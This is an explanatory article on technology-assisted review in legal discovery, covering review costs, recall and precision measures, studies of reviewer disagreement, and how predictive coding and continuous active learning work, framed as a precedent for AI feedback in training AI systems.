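# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery as a precedent for replacing costly human judgment

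## Document review in lawsuits and the cost of lawyers' reading

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which software ranks or classifies documents using human decisions or instructions. Lawyers use it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. In a large case, those documents may be among millions of emails, reports and messages, and for a long time the only way to sort them was to pay lawyers to read them. American courts began to accept software for part of this work in 2012. Since 2024, language models have started to do some of the work from written instructions.

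AI developers now face a similar cost. They train and evaluate their systems partly on the judgments of people, who pick the better of two answers or grade a finished piece of work. Judging a short answer takes about a minute. Judging a long task, meaning one that takes a skilled person hours or more to do, can also take a skilled person hours, so each judgment costs more as tasks get longer. Developers increasingly train or evaluate an AI system on another AI system's judgments, called AI feedback, instead of a person's. Lawyers made a comparable substitution years earlier, under scrutiny from judges and from opponents who had strong reasons to object. What does their experience show about replacing costly human judgment?

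### From request to production

Document discovery starts when one party to a lawsuit, the requesting party, asks another, the producing party, for documents. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the US federal courts, allows any party to serve such a request on any other. The text in FindLaw's *eDiscovery Federal Rule 34* covers writings, drawings, charts, photographs, sound recordings and other data in any medium, if the producing party has them in its possession, custody or control. The producing party searches its own files, generally at its own expense, and hands over documents that may help its opponent win.

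A document is responsive if it falls within what the requesting party asked for, which might be all communications about the safety testing of a certain drug over three years. "Relevant" is a more general term for anything that pertains to some inquiry, but Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, observe that practitioners often use the two words interchangeably. The term "document" now covers any single item that a party might have to produce, including a text message or a social media post.

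Rule 26 limits what a party can demand in discovery to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. It does not require discovery to be perfect. Courts judge proportionality by factors such as the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and whether the expense outweighs the likely benefit.

The work between the request and the handover has several stages. Practitioners usually describe them with a diagram from EDRM, an organisation that publishes standards for the field. EDRM (2026) reissued the diagram in September 2026 as EDRM 2.0. In the 2020 version, EDRM already warned that the diagram is conceptual and that a team may skip steps, reorder them or go back. Once the producing party has located its data and made sure nobody deletes them, the work runs roughly as follows.

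Collection means gathering data from mailboxes, servers, phones and other sources. Processing then automatically reduces the amount of data, for instance by removing exact duplicates, and converts files into formats that reviewers can open and search. In review, somebody evaluates the documents and decides which to hand over. Production means delivering those documents to the other side.

Reviewers make at least two decisions about a document: whether it is responsive and whether it is privileged. Privilege protects certain confidential communications, above all those between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a producing party may withhold a privileged document even when it is responsive. If reviewers miss a responsive document, the requesting party is deprived of evidence, whereas missing a privileged one reveals the producing party's legal advice to its opponent. A party that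 withholds documents must also give some indication that it has done so. Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, quotes guidance that recommends giving the other side a suitable description of the withheld material.

### Who reads, and how fast

In traditional document review, called linear review, people go through the documents one after another and record a decision on each. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe good practice in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-journal article with three authors from the review-software company Relativity. Reviewers are trained on the criteria before they begin, and they pass difficult documents to someone senior. A senior reviewer or a subject-matter expert (the senior lawyer whose judgment serves as the standard) rereads a share of each reviewer's work, commonly 5% to 15%.

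The lawyers who know the case best read only a small part of the collection. The first pass goes to junior associates at the law firm or to contract lawyers hired for the project by the firm or an outside supplier. In a model of discovery costs from George Washington University's law school, firms likewise divide review among contract attorneys and other lawyers at different hourly rates, and attorney time is the main driver of review and production costs.

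In 2012 the research organisation RAND described first-year associates and contract lawyers reviewing more than 50 documents an hour, or less than 72 seconds for each. The highest rate it had seen claimed was about 100 an hour.

Even that pace is too slow for the largest collections. Ahmadia and colleagues cite an antitrust case over the sweetener aspartame in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of eighty million pages. At a page and a half every 36 seconds, reading them once would take more than 530,000 hours, or about 270 years of full-time work for one lawyer. Even before TAR, lawyers didn't read such collections in full. They read only the documents that matched search terms, a practice Grossman and Cormack call keyword culling. Grossman and Cormack consider its results dramatically worse than those of reading everything, and say the profession accepted it as a necessary evil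 because exhaustive reading was affordable only in the smallest matters.

### RAND's account of where the money went

The best-known figures on these costs come from RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras. Eight very large companies shared cost data with them in exchange for confidentiality. Three made drugs, biotechnology or medical devices; the others were in communications, electronics, energy, household care products and insurance. Pace and Zakaras asked each company to choose at least five cases in which it had produced electronic documents, and obtained at least some reliable cost data on 57, a mixture of lawsuits and regulatory investigations. They also interviewed the companies' legal staff.

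In the typical case, review took about 73% of the money, processing 19% and collection 8%. These are medians across the cases with complete data, scaled to add up to 100, but later writers, including Ahmadia and colleagues, sometimes quote them as averages. About 70% of the money went to outside law firms, 26% to vendors and 4% to the companies' own staff and resources. Outside counsel were the main expense for review in 45 of the 49 cases that reported it.

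The eight companies volunteered and chose their own cases, so, as RAND stresses, they are not a representative sample, and the 73% figure is not an estimate for American litigation as a whole. The study's percentages also cover only the cost of producing documents. Preserving them beforehand is a separate expense, which most of the companies had never systematically tracked and some interviewees believed was higher than the cost of production. The study supports the narrower conclusion that when these companies produced documents, lawyers' reading was usually by far the largest expense.

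Pace and Zakaras then asked what it would take to reduce the cost of review to that of processing, the next largest item. Review would have to fall from 73 cents of each dollar to about 19, a cut of roughly three-quarters. They admit that the target is arbitrary, but they chose it because they thought complaints about the cost of discovery would probably continue after a smaller cut.

Cheaper labour was an obvious way to cut the cost of review, and companies were already moving work from law-firm associates to contract lawyers. RAND thought that American rates for contract lawyers might not fall any further. English-speaking lawyers in India or the Philippines charged far less, but sending documents abroad created problems with security, supervision, logistics and privilege. This part of the argument is a forecast about the labour market and could have turned out wrong.

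The argument about reading speed is stronger. At one hundred documents an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. A trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute with about half the normal comprehension, which comes to at most 600 words in 36 seconds, or about a page and a half. That allows no time for the document to load, for thinking about it or for clicking a button, and litigation documents are often long and technical. Unassisted reviewers therefore had little room to get faster.

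Vendors also offered ways of grouping documents so that reviewers could work faster. Near-duplicate detection groups documents with only small differences, clustering sorts them by shared keywords and concepts, and email threading assembles messages into conversations. Vendors claimed rates of 200, 300 or even 500 documents an hour. At 500, a reviewer would have just over seven seconds per document, which is plausible only if reviewers can routinely make one decision for dozens or hundreds of similar documents at once. RAND judged that this would work for some collections but not for most large ones.

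Halving the hourly rate and doubling the reading speed would together have met the target, so none of these measures had to meet it alone. RAND's case therefore depends on its view that neither was achievable for most large reviews. The evidence is better that reading speed could not be doubled than that hourly rates could not be halved.

Its own proposal was predictive coding, the kind of TAR in which a classifier learns from documents that lawyers have labelled. The few existing studies suggested that the method found at least as many documents of interest as human reviewers did. One, by the software vendor Equivio, estimated that it saved about 80% of lawyers' hours, not counting Equivio's own charges. But none of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review, and at the end of 2011 Pace and Zakaras could find no publicised case, with named parties and a named court, in which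 anyone had used it.

They offered several explanations. Litigants doubted whether the software could recognise privileged documents, handle highly technical ones or find a single crucial email. Outside law firms stood to lose income from review. Above all, no judge had squarely approved or disapproved of the method, and few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it in court. RAND urged public-spirited litigants to go first and do so openly, so that judges would have real results to rule on.

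### Counting what a review finds and misses

Whether cheaper review is acceptable depends on what it finds, which the field measures using methods from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search. To define these measures, suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 100 responsive ones, and a review by people, software or both identifies 200 documents as responsive.

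| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Set aside (the null set) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Richness, also called prevalence, is the share of the collection that is responsive. If 100 of 1,000 documents are responsive, richness is 10%. It does not depend on how well the review is done.

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Recall matters most to a requesting party. Precision is the share of the documents identified as responsive that actually are, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Low precision adds reading time if a person checks the selection before it goes out. Otherwise, the other side receives 120 documents it did not ask for. It is easy to raise either measure by letting the other fall. For example, a party that handed over all 1,000 documents would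 achieve perfect recall, with precision of 10%.

The null set consists of the documents that the review set aside as not responsive, 800 in this case. (Ahmadia and colleagues call it the discard set, and Grossman and Cormack use "null set" for the documents that a keyword search excluded.) Elusion is the share of the null set that is responsive, which here is 20 of 800, or 2.5%.

The review found 80% of the responsive documents, not the 97.5% that its elusion of 2.5% might suggest. Elusion divides the missed documents by everything in the null set, most of which was never responsive, rather than by all the responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example of a million documents, again with richness of 10%, in which elusion of 5% goes with recall of only 55%. Elusion is even more misleading when richness is lower. In a collection where 2% of the documents are responsive, a review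 that selected nothing would have elusion of 2%, better than the review in the table, and recall of zero.

A recall figure also depends on which part of the process it covers. If search terms match 80 of the 100 responsive documents and reviewers recognise 60 of those 80, the search terms have a recall of 80%, but the whole review has a recall of 60%. Grossman and Cormack insist on the figure for the whole review because it counts the reviewers' errors as well as the technology's.

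In a real lawsuit, nobody has the bottom row of the table, because filling it in would mean reading the whole collection, the expense everyone is trying to avoid. Lawyers can therefore only estimate recall. They compare the review's results, usually on a sample, with what Grossman and Cormack call a gold standard, the best available determination of which documents are responsive. That determination typically comes from a lawyer reading documents, and in the studies RAND surveyed, reviewers of the same documents often disagreed about which were responsive.

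## How far human reviewers agree on what is relevant

Deciding whether an email is responsive takes knowledge of the case and some interpretation of the request, which is often one long sentence drafted by the other side, so competent reviewers can reach different answers. A review is usually measured against one expert's judgment, so recall of 80% means that the review found 80% of the documents this expert would have accepted.

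Reviewers may depart from the expert because they are careless, because the request is unclear or because they disagree. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, give examples of each from the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. One request asked for documents about destroying or keeping records. A reviewer rejected a message whose writer expected to be busy shredding until 11 a.m., which can only have been careless. A reviewer also rejected an automatic notice telling an employee to delete old items because a mailbox was nearly full. The request was unclear about whether such notices counted, but the senior lawyer in charge had ruled that they did. Another email asked where the company should store the originals of some guarantees, and informed lawyers might disagree about whether it was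 relevant even with the senior lawyer's instructions.

Supervision and rereading reduce carelessness, and better instructions help when a request is unclear. None of these removes a real difference of opinion about what is relevant. If a reviewer scores low against the expert because of such a difference, the score doesn't mean that the reviewer did bad work.

### How often reviewers agree

The usual measure of agreement is overlap, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents both reviewers accept divided by the number at least one accepts. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 documents and each accepts 100, of which 60 are the same. Together they accept 140 different documents, so their overlap is 60/140, or 43%. They also both reject 860 documents, so they give the same answer on 920 of the 1,000, and their plain agreement is 92%. Where responsive documents are rare, plain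 agreement is high mainly because most documents are easy to reject.

Ellen Voorhees measured how far relevance judgments overlap in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), a study that Grossman and Cormack summarise. Her data came from TREC, an annual event run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where research groups test search methods on shared collections. Professional assessors made three sets of judgments on more than 13,000 documents, covering 49 topics. Overlap between any two sets was between 42% and 49%. The first assessor for each topic had written it, so that assessor's judgments could reasonably serve as the standard. Measured against them, the other two sets had recall of 53% and 62%. Voorhees concluded that 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for a search system, because people agreed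 with one another only to about that extent.

Her topics were not discovery requests, and many lawyers believed that legal requests were more precise and that lawyers were better judges of them. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested lawyers' consistency in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010). They used a real review in which more than 200 attorneys had read about two million documents to answer a demand from the US Department of Justice over the Verizon–MCI merger. Two new teams of professional reviewers then judged a random sample of 5,000 of those documents. By Grossman and Cormack's calculation, each new team's selections overlapped only about 16% with the original production, and the two teams' selections overlapped 28% with each other.

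The same study shows how much an accuracy figure depends on who sets the standard. Oot, a senior litigator at Verizon, ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the new teams had disagreed. Where they had agreed, their joint answer stood. The teams' recall was 77% and 84% against this standard, but only 49% and 53% against the original production. Neither standard is very good. The original production came from a large group of lawyers who presumably disagreed among themselves too, and the other standard counted the new teams as right whenever they agreed.

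Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot also had two companies classify the documents with software. Measured against the original production, the software had about the same recall as the new human teams and somewhat better precision (27% and 29%, against 20% and 18%). Oot's rulings couldn't serve as the standard here because one of the companies had used them in its process. Grossman and Cormack considered the result inconclusive, since changing the standard made far more difference than replacing people with software.

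In another comparison, which began as a company's attempt to choose a review supplier, five suppliers and two law firms judged the same documents. Thomas Barnett and Svetlana Godjevac, consultants at the records-management company Iron Mountain, described it in a 2011 paper for the *Workshop on Setting Standards for Searching Electronically Stored Information In Discovery Proceedings* at ICAIL, an international conference on AI and law. Each team had six to seventeen lawyers, who received a written protocol and about three hours of training on the case. The analysis covered 12,130 families, each an email with its attachments.

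The strictest team judged 23% of the families responsive and the most lenient 54%. All seven teams agreed on 43% of the families, judging 9% responsive and 34% not responsive. The company had planned to use the law firms' decisions as a control, but it concluded that neither firm was accurate enough for that, and it couldn't name a winner.

Any two of the seven teams gave the same answer on 75% of the families on average. Barnett and Godjevac considered this close to the Verizon data, where plain agreement between the new teams and the original production was 76% and 72%. The two sets of results differ much more in overlap, which was 55% for two of Barnett and Godjevac's teams with plain agreement of 75%, but about 16% in the Verizon data.

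Barnett and Godjevac attributed much of the disagreement to reviewers having to answer yes or no when documents are relevant to different degrees, so that each team draws the line in a different place. Their figures partly support this. The strictest team accepted 2,799 families, and the most lenient team accepted about 93% of those along with nearly 4,000 others, as one would expect if the two teams had similar views about which documents were more relevant. But a third team, which accepted 32% of all families, accepted only about 64% of the strictest team's selection. Those two teams must also have differed about which documents were more relevant, or made many mistakes.

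### What searching misses

None of this measures how much a review misses in total. The figure lawyers quote most often comes from David Blair and M. E. Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). As Grossman and Cormack describe it in their 2020 chapter, lawyers and paralegals worked through 51 requests for documents about an accident on the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway. They searched, read the results and searched again until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

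Blair and Maron's study of searching shows that people can be badly wrong about their own recall. About 79% of what the searchers retrieved was relevant, and seeing so many relevant documents probably made them think they had found nearly everything. The study doesn't show that a lawyer who reads a whole collection overlooks four-fifths of the evidence, because the searchers never saw most of the documents they missed. Blair and Maron doubted that the searchers could have done much better. Gerard Salton, another researcher in the field, thought that broader queries would have raised recall but lowered precision somewhat.

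### The 2011 comparison of TAR with manual review

To compare TAR with human review of every document, Grossman and Cormack needed results from both methods on the same requests, judged by the same standard. They used data from the 2009 TREC Legal Track, in which companies and universities carried out mock discovery reviews of 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. Lawyers had written an imaginary complaint and seven requests for documents, and a senior lawyer, called the topic authority, volunteered to oversee each request.

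The organisers set the standard in two steps. For each request, human reviewers judged a sample of about 7,000 documents, following guidelines from the topic authority. Participating teams could then appeal against any judgment they thought wrong. The topic authority decided the appeals, and judgments that nobody appealed stood.

Grossman and Cormack treated the human reviewers' first judgments, before any appeals, as a manual review, and used the sample to estimate how those reviewers would have performed on the whole collection. To represent TAR, they used the work of two of the eleven teams. H5, a company in San Francisco, had written large numbers of very specific search rules for one request. A University of Waterloo team that included Cormack had handled four requests using both searching and a learning program originally built to filter spam. The two teams read between 0.5% and 4.1%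 of the collection for each request. Waterloo spent 118 hours reviewing documents for its four requests.

| Subject of the request | Manual reviewers | Recall: TAR | Recall: manual | Precision: TAR | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals described as meeting accounting standard FAS 140 | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
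| Financial forecasts | Professional reviewers | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professional reviewers | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling on it | Professional reviewers | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

TAR had much better precision than manual review on four of the five requests and much better recall on two. The differences in recall on the other three requests, and in average recall, were not statistically significant. These results support the claim that TAR found at least as many relevant documents as manual review and selected far fewer irrelevant ones, with a small fraction of the reading.

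On every request, TAR also exceeded Voorhees's practical limit of 65% recall and 65% precision. One likely reason is that the teams could consult the topic authority for up to ten hours. Voorhees derived her limit from people who judged independently, and a team that can ask the topic authority what counts as relevant should agree with that authority more often.

Grossman and Cormack then looked at why the professional reviewers had missed documents on two requests, one about destroying documents and one about football. They examined 211 documents that the reviewers had rejected but both the TAR team and the topic authority had accepted. By their count, 65% were responsive on any reasonable reading. Another 31% were responsive under the topic authority's guidelines, though someone reading only the request might have thought otherwise, and the remaining 4% were debatable.

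This is good evidence that carelessness was common, but much weaker evidence that real differences of opinion were rare. The 211 documents excluded any borderline document on which the topic authority agreed with the reviewer. Grossman and Cormack also did the sorting themselves, and one of them had worked on the winning side for the football request.

### Objections to the comparison

*Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) collects the main criticisms, several of them from the information scientist William Webber and from William Dimm, who wrote an unpublished book on predictive coding. The first is that a person had reviewed every document Waterloo submitted, so nobody can tell how much of its high precision came from the software. Grossman and Cormack had claimed only that a process combining software and people could do better than people reading everything,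 and that claim stands. But the comparison gives no direct evidence about unfiltered review, in which the software's selection is final.

The choice of teams is another problem, because Grossman and Cormack wrote that they had picked the two most likely to show that TAR could improve on manual review. Across all 24 submissions from the eleven teams, average recall was 41%, below the manual reviewers' 59%, although average precision was higher, at 51% against 32%. This comparison is rough because the teams' averages cover all seven requests and the manual figures only five. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack say that most of the TAR methods at TREC gave inferior results. The 2011 result therefore applies to two particular methods used by skilled people, and doesn't show that a product works as well because its vendor calls it TAR.

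Keeling and colleagues also describe the manual reviewers as inexperienced volunteers who went through the documents once, with little quality control. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the low recall, because the law students had recall of 76% and 80%, while lawyers working for professional review firms had the lowest figures, 25% and 37%. Weak supervision is more plausible, because Webber found that results varied widely between individual reviewers. When he left out the most unusual reviewers and gave their share to the others, the manual results generally improved on every request but one. A better-managed team would probably have narrowed the gap.

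The appeals process raises the hardest questions about the comparison. Only the TAR teams could appeal, and nobody argued for the manual reviewers. The topic authorities knew which side would gain from each ruling, and they decided about 90% of appeals in favour of the TAR teams. The eleven teams appealed about 32% of their disagreements with the reviewers on average, but of the two teams in the comparison, one appealed more than half and the other 97.5%.

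The organisers' sampling method could have magnified any bias. They sampled relatively few of the documents that no team had selected, so each one represented many others, and an appeal over one of them could count up to 150 times as much as an appeal over another document. When Webber calculated results for the sample alone, without this weighting, the law students' precision on one request rose from 5% to 41%. The 41% is too high, because the sample had a higher proportion of responsive documents than the collection, but such a large change means that the 5% deserves little confidence.

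Grossman and Cormack had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that when a TAR team overlooked a reviewer's mistake and did not appeal, the mistake became part of the standard and counted in the reviewers' favour. The reviewers also had more detailed guidance than the teams, and the richer sample may have kept them more alert than reading hundreds of thousands of mostly useless emails would have. These are reasonable points about bias in the reviewers' favour, but they leave open the possibility that topic authorities leaned towards the only side they heard from.

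Finally, the comparison covered five requests in one famous collection. Keeling and colleagues add that a more realistic test would have compared predictive coding with the usual practice of having people review documents that match search terms. That criticism is fair, but such a test probably wouldn't help the case for human reviewers, since they can't identify relevant documents that the search terms have excluded.

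### The case for human reviewers

Robert Keeling, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, and his co-authors from AT&T and the consulting firm Ankura say they use predictive coding in almost all their matters. They do not want lawyers to go back to reading everything, but they argue that lawyers should review what the software selects, because people improve the selection, protect confidential material and recognise the most important documents.

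They tested the first point on a real case with more than ten million documents. They set the software to find 75% of the responsive documents. At that level, about 81% of its selections were responsive. First-level reviewers then checked the selections under a protocol written by subject-matter experts. In a random sample of 1,602 selected documents, the reviewers accepted 1,384 and rejected 218. The experts, who didn't know the reviewers' decisions, agreed with 161 of the rejections and thought the other 57 were responsive.

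Keeling and colleagues conclude that the combined process achieved 96.4% precision while losing less than three percentage points of recall. The precision figure does not follow from their numbers. The 96.4% is the share of the software's 1,602 selections left after subtracting the 57 that reviewers wrongly rejected. Precision is the share of the 1,384 accepted documents that were responsive, and the published results give no expert verdict on those. As a rough estimate, if 81% of the software's selections were responsive, about 309 were not. The reviewers correctly removed 161 of these, leaving about 148 among the documents they accepted, which would put precision at about 89%. On these figures, the reviewers improved the selection, but they removed only about half of the irrelevant documents, and about a quarter of their rejections were mistakes.

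As examples of important documents, Keeling and colleagues took 1,015 exhibits from the same case, mostly documents that lawyers had used when questioning witnesses before trial. The software had scored each document from 0 to 100 for its similarity to responsive documents. Half of the exhibits scored above 95, but 42% scored below 90, and the lowest scored 1.31. So a lawyer who looked only at the highest scores would have missed many of the documents that turned out to matter. That is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that people are better than software at finding important documents. The software had learned to predict responsiveness, not importance, and the exhibits included only documents that lawyers had already found and chosen.

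The argument about confidentiality depends less on measurement, because a review with excellent recall can still disclose documents that should have stayed private. A party that hands over a privileged document by mistake may lose the right to keep the advice private, and even if the opponent returns the document, its lawyers may have learned something from it. Other documents may contain trade secrets or someone's medical records. In a 2012 survey of law firms and in-house lawyers, 66% said the risk of handing over something by accident would inhibit their use of predictive coding.

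### How disagreement limits measured recall

When reviewers disagree with the expert, having them check the software's selections can lower recall. Suppose the expert would accept 300 documents. The software finds all 300 and passes them to a reviewer, who rejects 100. The producing party hands over the other 200, so recall by the expert's standard is 67%, even though the software made no mistakes. If the software had found only 270 and the reviewer had again rejected a third, the party would have handed over 180, and recall would have been 60%. Better software can raise recall to two-thirds at most, because the reviewer rejects a third of what the expert would accept.

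The example is close to a real case. In a 2026 test on opioid-industry documents, contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted (Cormack and Grossman, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, 2026). With those lawyers making the final decision, recall could not have exceeded about 66%. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack expected even a competent reviewer to recognise no more than about 70% of the responsive documents. If search terms, software and reviewers each let through 70% of the responsive documents that reach them, recall for the whole review is about 34%.

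A recall figure doesn't show why the reviewer rejected the missing third. Some of those rejections may be obvious mistakes, and others may be decisions that a careful lawyer could reasonably make. Removing the reviewer raises measured recall in both cases.

Having the expert read everything would raise the limit but not remove it. In 2017 Cormack and Grossman published an experiment in which one expert, a state archivist, judged the same documents twice. His two sets of judgments overlapped by 81% for documents under a legal hold (a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit), 60% for public records and 64% for restricted records. These figures are much higher than those for different reviewers, but they come from one man making archival decisions. If he accepted the same number of documents each time, an overlap of 60% means that he accepted only 75% of his original selection the second time, which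 is his recall measured against his own earlier judgments.

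## How predictive coding learns from lawyers and what it decides

Predictive coding software learns what counts as responsive from lawyers' labels, which are inconsistent, and then scores the documents nobody has read.

### Turning words into a score

The software first breaks each document into features, usually the words, phrases or word fragments it contains. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features in a document. Suppose the request is for documents about destroying records. After training, "shred" might have a weight of +2.1, "retention" +1.6, "delete" +0.9 and "lunch" −0.8. Every document might start at −3.0, because most documents aren't responsive. An email that contains all four words would score 0.8, and one that contains only "lunch" would score −3.8.

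The training algorithm sets these weights by adjusting them until most of the documents that lawyers accepted score high and most of those they rejected score low.

Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that two algorithms of this kind, logistic regression and the support vector machine, had proved most effective for TAR. Logistic regression converts the total score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 0.8 becomes 69% and −3.8 becomes about 2%. A support vector machine treats each document as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It finds the boundary that best separates responsive from non-responsive documents, and a document's score is its distance from that boundary.

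Such a classifier can easily miss a responsive document that uses different vocabulary from the labelled examples. The result therefore depends heavily on which documents the lawyers label, and the main methods differ in how they choose those documents.

### The two-stage method

The older method, which Ahmadia and colleagues equate with the trade name "TAR 1", trains a classifier and then applies it to the whole collection. Lawyers start by labelling a random sample, called the control set, which they keep out of training to measure how well the classifier handles documents it hasn't learned from.

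Next the lawyers label a separate training set. The software trains on it and scores the control set, and the lawyers compare the scores with their own decisions. They add training documents and repeat the process until the results settle, which practitioners call stabilisation.

The lawyers then choose a cutoff score. If the control set contains 100 responsive documents and 80 of them score above the cutoff, the classifier should find roughly 80% of the responsive documents in the collection. A lower cutoff raises recall but lets in more irrelevant documents. The software applies the chosen cutoff to everything the lawyers haven't labelled.

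A control set is expensive when responsive documents are rare. At 1% richness, lawyers must label about 10,000 random documents to get 100 responsive ones. If they want a validation sample to estimate recall after the review, they have to label that too.

Lawyers can pick the training documents at random or with keywords, an approach called simple passive learning. In simple active learning, the software picks them, usually by uncertainty sampling, which selects the documents whose scores are closest to the boundary between relevant and not relevant.

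A classifier trained on a random sample of documents can miss some types of relevant documents. Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about ten relevant emails but probably no more than one relevant spreadsheet. The classifier might then treat spreadsheets in general as irrelevant.

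### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL) combines training and review in one loop. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that needs very little setup. A lawyer supplies one responsive document or writes a mock one based on the wording of the request. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily labels them not responsive. If 1% of the collection is responsive, about 99 of those labels will be right.

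The software trains a classifier, removes the 100 random documents and gives the highest-scoring unread document to a reviewer. It adds the reviewer's decision to the training set and trains again with another 100 random documents. The second batch has two documents, the third has three, and later batches grow by about 10% each time. The loop continues until the lawyers decide they have found enough relevant documents, which is difficult to judge.

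Each judgment therefore serves both as training and as the review decision on that document. CAL needs no control set, and nobody has to decide when training is complete. It selects the documents most likely to be responsive, whereas uncertainty sampling selects those whose responsiveness is most uncertain. Cormack and Grossman cite research by David Lewis and William Gale, who found that choosing likely documents works well when few documents are relevant, as in most lawsuits.

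The disadvantage of continuous active learning (CAL) is that a person has to read every responsive document the review finds. Cormack and Grossman (2016) note in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* that CAL's labelling effort grows in proportion to the number of relevant documents. Their alternative, scalable CAL (S-CAL), limits the labelling.

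S-CAL starts with a large random sample of the collection and works down the ranking in growing batches, as CAL does. Once the batches are big, the reviewer labels only a few documents drawn at random from each, and the method weights those labels to represent the rest. If the reviewer labels 30 documents from a batch of 300 and marks six as responsive, S-CAL estimates that the batch contains 60 responsive documents. A final classifier trained on all the labels then sorts the whole collection. The amount of labelling depends on the size of the starting sample, so it need not increase with the collection.

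### What the lawyers delegate

Lawyers can use the same scores to delegate more or less of the review to software. If the software only sets the reading order and people eventually read everything, a wrong score just delays a document. Lawyers delegate more when they stop partway down the ranking or apply a cutoff. Nobody reads the documents below that point, so a wrong score can deprive the requesting party of evidence. They delegate most when the software also makes the final decision on what to hand over, because a wrong score can then send irrelevant or privileged documents to the other side.

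In filtered review, a person checks each document the software selects, while in unfiltered review the software's selection is final. In both, people usually leave most of the null set (the documents the software did not select) unread.

Grossman and Cormack say that filtered review is more common than unfiltered review in litigation. Producing parties want to withhold privileged and irrelevant documents, and reading documents before handing them over also teaches them about their own case. Some parties accept unfiltered review when costs matter more or the collection probably contains little confidential material, for example when responding to a "second request", in which US antitrust authorities investigating a merger demand documents. Grossman and Cormack recommend CAL for filtered review and simple active learning, in which they include S-CAL, for unfiltered review.

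### The 2014 experiment

Cormack and Grossman's 2014 experiment compared continuous active learning (CAL) with two-stage methods in filtered review on eight review tasks. Four tasks came from the Enron emails of the 2009 TREC Legal Track and four from real legal matters. The collections ranged from about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents, and between 0.25% and 3.92% of the documents in each were relevant.

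When a method needed a label, a program supplied the decision a reviewer had made in an earlier review, so no lawyer read anything new for the experiment. These decisions were imperfect. In one of the real matters, only 31% of the documents the reviewer had accepted were responsive by the final standard. That standard came from TREC's adjudicated samples for the Enron tasks and from the documents the parties eventually produced for the others.

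All the methods used the same learning algorithm and handled documents in batches of 1,000. CAL and uncertainty sampling started from the same 1,000 documents, drawn from keyword search results, while the main version of passive learning used only random documents. The methods were compared by how many documents a person would have to read, in training and review together, to reach 75% recall.

The table gives these numbers in thousands. "Best" means the training-set size that turned out to need the least reading, which lawyers could not have known in advance.

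| Task | Richness | CAL | Uncertainty sampling: best | Uncertainty sampling: 2,000 training documents | Uncertainty sampling: 8,000 training documents | Random training: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" deals | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 10 | 56 |
| FAS 140 deals | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 14 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 10 | 99 |
| Football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 13 | 35 |
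| Matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 12 | 85 |
| Matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 11 | 20 |
| Matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 53 | 37 |

CAL needed less reading than random training on every task, even when random training had the benefit of hindsight. The difference ranged from less than twofold to more than sixteenfold.

CAL's main advantage over uncertainty sampling was that nobody had to guess when to stop training. With the best training-set size, uncertainty sampling needed at most 2,000 more documents than CAL, and on two tasks it needed the same number. But if lawyers had stopped training at 2,000 documents, the first task would have required 237,000 documents instead of 7,000. The experiment also left control sets out of the document counts for the two-stage methods. Including them, as one would in practice, would have widened CAL's lead.

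CAL could fail too. On the financial forecasts task, only two of the 1,000 random documents used to start it were responsive, and CAL then needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search.

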